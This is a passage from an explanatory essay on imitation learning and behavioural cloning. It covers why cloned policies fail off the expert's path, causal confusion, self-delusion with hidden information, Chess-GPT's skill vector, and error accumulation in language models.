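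The results on network size may not apply to other kinds of learner. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn by trial and error and estimate how well each action serves a given goal. Larger networks greatly improved the agents' ability to stitch, and made more difference than the use of temporal difference learning, the technique researchers usually credit with stitching.

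These agents had the goal as an input and had trained on reward, but they still had trouble in unfamiliar states. In one task, they learned to carry boxes between neighboring quarters of a grid and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. An agent could do this in two familiar stages, but it might move one box ahead of the others and create an arrangement it had never seen in training. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare this to the problem Ross and colleagues described for imitation.

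The results show that specifying the goal isn't enough to make a clone reach it, and that part of what is missing is knowledge of how places and actions connect. But receiving a goal is different from having one. A lookup table can use "airport" as an index without trying to get anywhere, so it is fair to object to treating these clones as examples of systems with goals.

### What robustness requires

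Two theorems generalize the connection between robustness and environment models. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, meaning a model of which things affect which. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that this model becomes more accurate as the agent succeeds more reliably at longer goals. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to align a clone's representations with the environment's dynamics.

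An agent's choices between goals can reveal such a model. Suppose a car on the verge will make ten separate attempts to return to the lane by turning sharply left. Before it starts, it must commit to succeeding either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A reliable agent picks whichever is more likely. If it picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and "at most $k$" from 7 onward, its choices imply that a sharp left turn works about 70 percent of the time. We can infer this from its behavior without finding the number in its weights.

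Each theorem implies that an agent without a good enough environment model cannot perform well across the whole range of changes or goals, whatever the agent is trying to do. A clone that doesn't know how a car behaves on gravel will therefore fail in some of these situations, whether or not it has the driver's goal.

The theorems do not show that a clone that drifts lacks a model, which would be the converse. A clone might have a model of how the car responds on gravel and still fail because it misreads the camera image, or because the model does not affect its steering. The theorems also do not show that every recovery requires a model. A policy that does nothing brings both of the two-number systems back to zero without one, because the same action happens to be safe in both. The theorems apply to harder cases, where different circumstances or goals call for different actions.

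Having a model of the environment also does not imply having the expert's goal, since the model, like the facts about the ramp in the corridor, can serve other goals equally well. In the 2025 theorem, the agent receives its goals as inputs, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions would have a good model of its environment and pursue whichever goal it received.

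## Failures that come from misreading the situation

Some clones fail in ordinary situations, where the log holds plenty of examples of the right action, because they respond to the wrong part of the scene. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks fit the log well, but only the second drives well. Mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for what prompts it is called *causal confusion*.

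The first network had enough examples of braking for pedestrians, since it trained on the same drives as the second. Its failure doesn't clearly show that it lacks a goal, because a person who mistook the light for a collision warning might also wait for it before braking.

### Why an extra input can make a clone worse

An invented example shows how a clone can learn to brake based on the light rather than on seeing a pedestrian. In a drive of 200 steps, a pedestrian is in front of the car for 20 consecutive steps, and the driver brakes during exactly those steps. The light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. On 3 percent of steps, at random, the clone misses a pedestrian or detects one who isn't there. Suppose training finds the rule that makes the fewest errors on an unlimited number of such drives.

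| Inputs | Best rule for predicting the driver | Errors on the log | When the clone drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brake when the camera shows a pedestrian | 3% | Brakes on 97% of the steps where it should |
| Camera and light | Brake when the light is already on and the camera shows a pedestrian | 0.8% | Never brakes |

The second rule predicts the driver's braking better, though it looks perverse. The light is off for 180 steps of each drive, and the driver starts to brake on only one of them. On the other 179, the camera produces about 5.4 false alarms. When the camera signals a pedestrian and the light is off, the chance that the driver is starting to brake is therefore only $0.97/(0.97+5.37)$, or 15 percent. Once the clone is driving, it never brakes, so the light never comes on.

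A longer log of the same kind wouldn't help, since the rule would still fit best even if the log were unlimited. Recordings from a car with a faulty light would help, and so would better vision. If the camera never erred, braking for pedestrians would fit the log perfectly, and using the light couldn't improve the fit.

The 15 percent figure is also relevant to the clone's goal. Anyone who cared about not hitting people would brake at a 15 percent chance of a pedestrian, because a needless stop does far less harm than hitting someone. The clone drives on because its loss counts a needless stop and a failure to brake as equally bad. Its misreading of the light explains why its estimate is so low, but not why it drives on at 15 percent.

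De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the Atari game Pong, for example, they printed that action on the screen as a small number. The clone trained with the number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the clone trained without it, but scored lower when it played. Clones with the ordinary inputs approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did.

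A misleading input can't be identified by how strongly it correlates with the expert's action. In one version of the task with the car in the valley, the two inputs the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about its action, while the previous action, which the expert didn't use, carried 0.65 bits.

Wang and colleagues trained driving networks in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and needed an average of 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A clone that sees recent observations can work out what the expert did a moment ago, and repeating it is usually a good prediction.

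*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports that clones trained to drive through simulated towns stopped too often and had trouble starting again. In the training data, a car standing at a red light almost always stays still at the next step, so the clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Training on more data sometimes made them drive worse in unfamiliar surroundings, because the recordings added routine driving faster than they added variety.

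### Whether causal confusion is a separate problem

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object to the causal diagnosis because the clone can see every variable that matters in the experiments with an added previous action. Ordinary cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering all situations and a policy class that contains the expert's policy. They conclude that the failure is another case of covariate shift, caused by too little data or by a policy class that can't match the expert.

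The invented example fits their account, because the trouble starts with a camera that records less than the driver saw. But their objection doesn't make the problem easier for someone who has only a log. "Unlimited data that cover all situations" is a much stronger condition than having a large log, and real cameras do miss pedestrians.

The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to find which states the clone reaches, then adjust the training on the existing demonstrations to suit those states. This works only if the expert visited all of those states at least occasionally. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the environment, and keep the ones that earn the most reward. In two control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the misleading input. An episode's total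 reward doesn't identify that input, but a policy that waits for its own brake light before braking earns little reward. Information about the objective can therefore correct a misreading even if only the training procedure, not the clone, receives it.

An experiment in *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) supports the emphasis on coverage. The researchers trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every episode. The robot had to remember how many buttons it had pressed, so they added a training loss that made its vision network predict that number. The network's count became more accurate on new runs by the expert, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5 to 19.0 percent.

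So a network can keep track of its situation along the expert's path and lose track of it elsewhere. The argument for a missing goal assumes that the clone still registers its situation after it leaves that path, and a test on the expert's states can't establish this. A simpler input did help the robots. Sobol Mark and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and gave the policy only those. A clumsy run and a clean one then give the policy much the same input, so the existing demonstrations cover both.

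### Actions that a clone takes as evidence

A clone can also misread its situation when the expert knew something the clone doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then trains on recordings of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew.

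Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the expert opens. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1\cdot\tfrac12}{1\cdot\tfrac12 + 0\cdot\tfrac12} = 1$$

When the model has to choose a box without access to $\theta$, it imitates the overall frequencies and opens either box with probability one half. Suppose it picks box 1 and then applies the same formula to its own choice. It now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. The true probability is still one half, because the model's choice didn't depend on where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

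The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. It leaves out the factor for the expert's probability of taking that action, so the model learns only from what happens next.

The error can grow over repeated choices. In a second example, one of five levers pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it treats its own pull as the expert's, it updates the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any one other lever, by a factor of

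$$\frac{0.6}{0.1}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75} = 6\times\tfrac13 = 2$$

The failed pull *doubles* the odds in favor of lever 3. After five failures in a row, a model that started with no preference gives lever 3 a probability of 89 percent. Without the first factor, each failure would divide the odds by three, and the probability after five would be about 0.1 percent.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of each model, in which lever 1 is the best. In one run, the deluded model pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times. In another it mostly pulled lever 2, and in the third it happened to settle on lever 1. In all three of its runs, the model that treated its actions as interventions tried several levers and ended up mostly pulling lever 1.

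More demonstrations don't solve this problem, because even a log of every possible sequence of pulls and payouts would omit what the expert knew. Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning can fail with unlimited data when there is a hidden cause like this. It helps if the expert, who knows the best lever, says what it would have done at each of the clone's turns. The problem also mostly disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact, for instance if the best lever has a lamp on it.

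The model that keeps pulling lever 3 acts like an expert who is convinced that lever 3 is best. Like the misinformed planner in the corridor, it acts sensibly on a false belief, but the model's own actions produced its belief. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the goal of winning. The persistence also fits poorly with the claim that clones lack only data, because no amount of the expert's recordings would correct it.

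Leo Gao makes a related point in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A doctor who already knows a patient's allergies doesn't ask about them. A clone trained on that doctor's consultations, without access to what the doctor knew, will ask just as rarely. If $z$ stands for the hidden fact, the best imitation is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s,z)$$

Drawing an action from this mixture is equivalent to guessing $z$ and then acting as confidently as if one had observed it, so the clone prescribes as though it had read the file. Gao thinks this is one reason why language models such as GPT-3 made up facts, and worries that nothing in the clone's behavior shows that it has guessed.

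The mismatch can also go the other way, with the clone knowing more than its demonstrator. The clone will then gather information it doesn't need and make a decision as poor as the demonstrator's. Mismatched skills can also cause failures, even when both have the same information. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a clone that is bad at arithmetic will seldom use one either.

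Guessing and then acting on the guess can be a reasonable strategy. Ortega and colleagues note that it is the same as *Thompson sampling*, a respectable way to choose between levers, provided that the learner updates only on the outcomes. But a doctor may get only one attempt, and can ask instead of guessing. An agent that wanted the patient to get well and knew it hadn't seen the file would ask, so a clone that doesn't is matching the doctor's behavior without adjusting for its own ignorance. Gao expects reinforcement learning to discourage this, because overconfidence lowers reward, though he also warns that optimizing a flawed reward causes other problems.

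### Chess-GPT after twenty random moves

The hidden fact was about the world in the box and lever examples, but it can also be about the expert. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, together known as Chess-GPT, on the records of 16 million online chess games. They were trained only to predict the next character of a record. They never received the rules or a picture of the board, and were not rewarded for winning.

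The larger model has 50 million weights, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. Its win rate, counting a draw as half a win, was 69.6 percent against the lowest level of Stockfish, a strong chess program that can play at reduced strength. When Karvonen started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, the win rate fell to 16.7 percent.

In a post about the experiment, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that the model may be predicting the moves of weak players. If a game begins with 20 random moves, the players are probably bad at chess, so a model that predicts the rest of the record well should predict weak moves. The same behavior could also look like a clone that has left the expert's path and can't recover.

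Karvonen tested this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. After each layer, the network's activity at one point in the text is a list of 512 numbers. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale of chess strength. It was right for 90.5 percent of players in ordinary games. The same kind of probe was right for 69.3 percent on an untrained network, so training had added considerable information about skill. In 4,000 games with random openings, the probe classified 99.4 percent of players as low-skill.

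A probe can only show that the information is present, so Karvonen also changed it. He averaged the 512 numbers over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a "skill vector" $v$. While the model played, he added a multiple of it to the activity in several layers:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the activity toward what is typical of games between strong players, and a negative one moves it the other way. The table gives win rates over 5,000 games for each setting.

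| Model and start | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million weights, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million weights, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million weights, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Added luck from random openings would pull any player's win rate toward 50 percent, so it doesn't explain why the larger model fell far below that. A control with Stockfish also shows that random openings don't erase an advantage in skill. Level 2 beat level 0 in 81.2 percent of games both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and in 77.9 percent after 40 random moves. Level 2 always played white, which may have helped it a little.

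The vector restored 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points that the larger model had lost, or about half. The rest of the loss may be an ordinary failure to generalize to strange positions, or the model may have more ability that such a crude method can't bring out. A small multiple of the vector has no effect, and a large one makes the model print random characters. Karvonen says it's difficult to tell which explanation is right.

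The model's internal representation of the board may also become inaccurate. Another set of probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6 percent accuracy, but they were tested on ordinary games. The password robot's count was also reliable on the expert's runs, so this result doesn't rule out errors in more unusual games.

### How far to trust the skill vector

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study, gives reasons to be careful with this kind of experiment. It examines how a different chess network, with 270 million weights, represents absolute pins, in which a piece may not move because that would expose its own king. A probe performed well above several baselines at detecting pins from the network's activity, and shifting the activity along the corresponding direction changed the network's evaluation of positions.

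Two controls made this result less impressive. A "placebo" direction, representing the broader fact that a king and an attacking piece are in line, had a larger effect at the same strength, although it was nearly perpendicular to the first direction. The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even when its evaluation did.

The second problem affects Karvonen's result less, because win rates depend on the moves the model actually played. The first problem is more serious. Without a comparison with other vectors of the same size, it's uncertain whether the vector changed the model's skill. It might, for instance, have moved the activity back toward what is typical of normal games. Subtracting the vector made the models much worse, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since many changes to a network can damage its play. The best evidence for Karvonen's interpretation is that the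 probe, the prediction about weak players and the improvement all agree.

### Ability without the aim of winning

If the interpretation is roughly right, missing data can't explain the whole collapse. The vector is the same in every position and doesn't specify which move to play in any of them. A model that wins 43 percent of games with it must already have been able to find much better moves than the ones it was playing without it.

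This makes Chess-GPT a better case for a missing goal than any car on the gravel. The positions were still winnable for a stronger player, and the model could play better than it did. It resembles Christiano's robot, which knocks over blocks that it could have stacked, except that Chess-GPT is a real network trained with the ordinary cloning loss. The measure of goal-directedness by Everitt and colleagues, which compares what a system achieves with what its abilities allow, gives a similar verdict. If random play wins almost nothing, the larger model scores at most $69.6/72.3$, or 0.96, from the normal start. After a random opening, it scores at most $16.7/43.2$, or 0.39. (This counts the play that the vector brings out as part of the model's abilities, which one could dispute.)

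Chess-GPT apparently plays worse because the opening was silly, which a player trying to win wouldn't do. The natural conclusion is that it is predicting a player's moves rather than trying to win.

However, weak players are also trying to win, so a good prediction of their play still consists of moves that aim at winning, only less competently. In the formula for maximum entropy goal-directedness, the random opening would lower the competence $\beta$ and leave the utility function $U$ unchanged. On Dennett's view, one could then still describe Chess-GPT as wanting to win but playing badly.

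However, that description leaves out what controls the level of play. A human beginner plays badly because they don't know better moves, whereas Chess-GPT could have produced better moves but didn't, seemingly because they didn't suit the player it was predicting. It may contain many mechanisms for winning at chess, but it uses them only as far as the game record suggests the player would.

The same mechanism could make errors compound. If Chess-GPT blunders, the blunder enters the game record as evidence that the player is weak, which makes another blunder more likely. This would be a self-delusion about the player's skill rather than about which lever is best. Karvonen's experiment doesn't test this, because the random moves came from outside the model.

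### Language models that continue from bad text

Models of ordinary text behave similarly. Karvonen recalls in a post that GPT-3, when asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, answered two. A straight-faced answer is a reasonable prediction of what follows such a question in a text. GPT-3 could pick out nonsense questions when the prompt told it to answer them with "yo be real", so its first answer was poor evidence of what it could recognize.

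Whether a language model's errors accumulate is a separate question, and early measurements suggested that they need not. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on Wikipedia articles and compared its continuations of real text with its continuations of text it had generated. If errors compounded, the continuations of generated text should have been worse, and increasingly so as the generated text grew longer.

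On most automatic measures of quality, continuations of real text scored within about 1 percent of continuations of generated text, and the gap didn't clearly widen as the preceding text grew from 20 to 60 words. On a scale from 0 to 5, human judges rated the quality of continuations at 3.74 after 20 real words and 3.72 after 20 generated ones. After 60 words, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. The judges found a larger difference, around 3 percent, in how well the continuations fitted the preceding text, but that gap didn't grow much either.

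He and colleagues then deliberately damaged the passage the model was continuing. Shuffling its words lowered the quality of what followed by roughly 6 to 9 percent, and replacing 30 percent of them with random words lowered it by about 10 percent. But the effect faded as the model went on writing, which they called *self-recovery*. After a shuffled passage about an air force officer, for example, it soon wrote fairly fluent sentences about a wing commander who replaced him and a wing that scored nine victories.

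It is recovery in a fairly weak sense. An encyclopedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, and text mostly scored well on the measures if it looked like Wikipedia, whether or not it was true. In one sample, the model's continuation of its own text made the subject chief flying instructor at "Moth City". He et al. also point out that a model that ignores the previous words when picking each new one would easily pass their test. Like the policy that does nothing in a stable system, it returns to normal because nothing earlier can affect it.

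Errors do more harm in tasks with right answers. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that errors in a language model's context make further errors more likely. This would be expected if the model treats its own mistakes as it would another writer's, as evidence of what kind of text it is continuing. Ortega and colleagues had warned that a model will take its own statements as evidence if it treats them as observations, like the user's words, rather than as actions. Simpler causes could also contribute, such as a wrong intermediate result that later steps rely on.

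Tsui, also in 2025, found that language models can correct a mistake in someone else's text but leave the same mistake in their own until a prompt triggers the correction. As with Chess-GPT, the model has the ability but doesn't use it. A model trying to reach the right answer would have every reason to correct its own work too. Missing examples may still be part of the explanation, because published writing rarely shows a mistake followed by its repair. But in that case the model lacks examples of *when* to make a correction it can already make, which is a different gap from that of a car trained without any examples of gravel.
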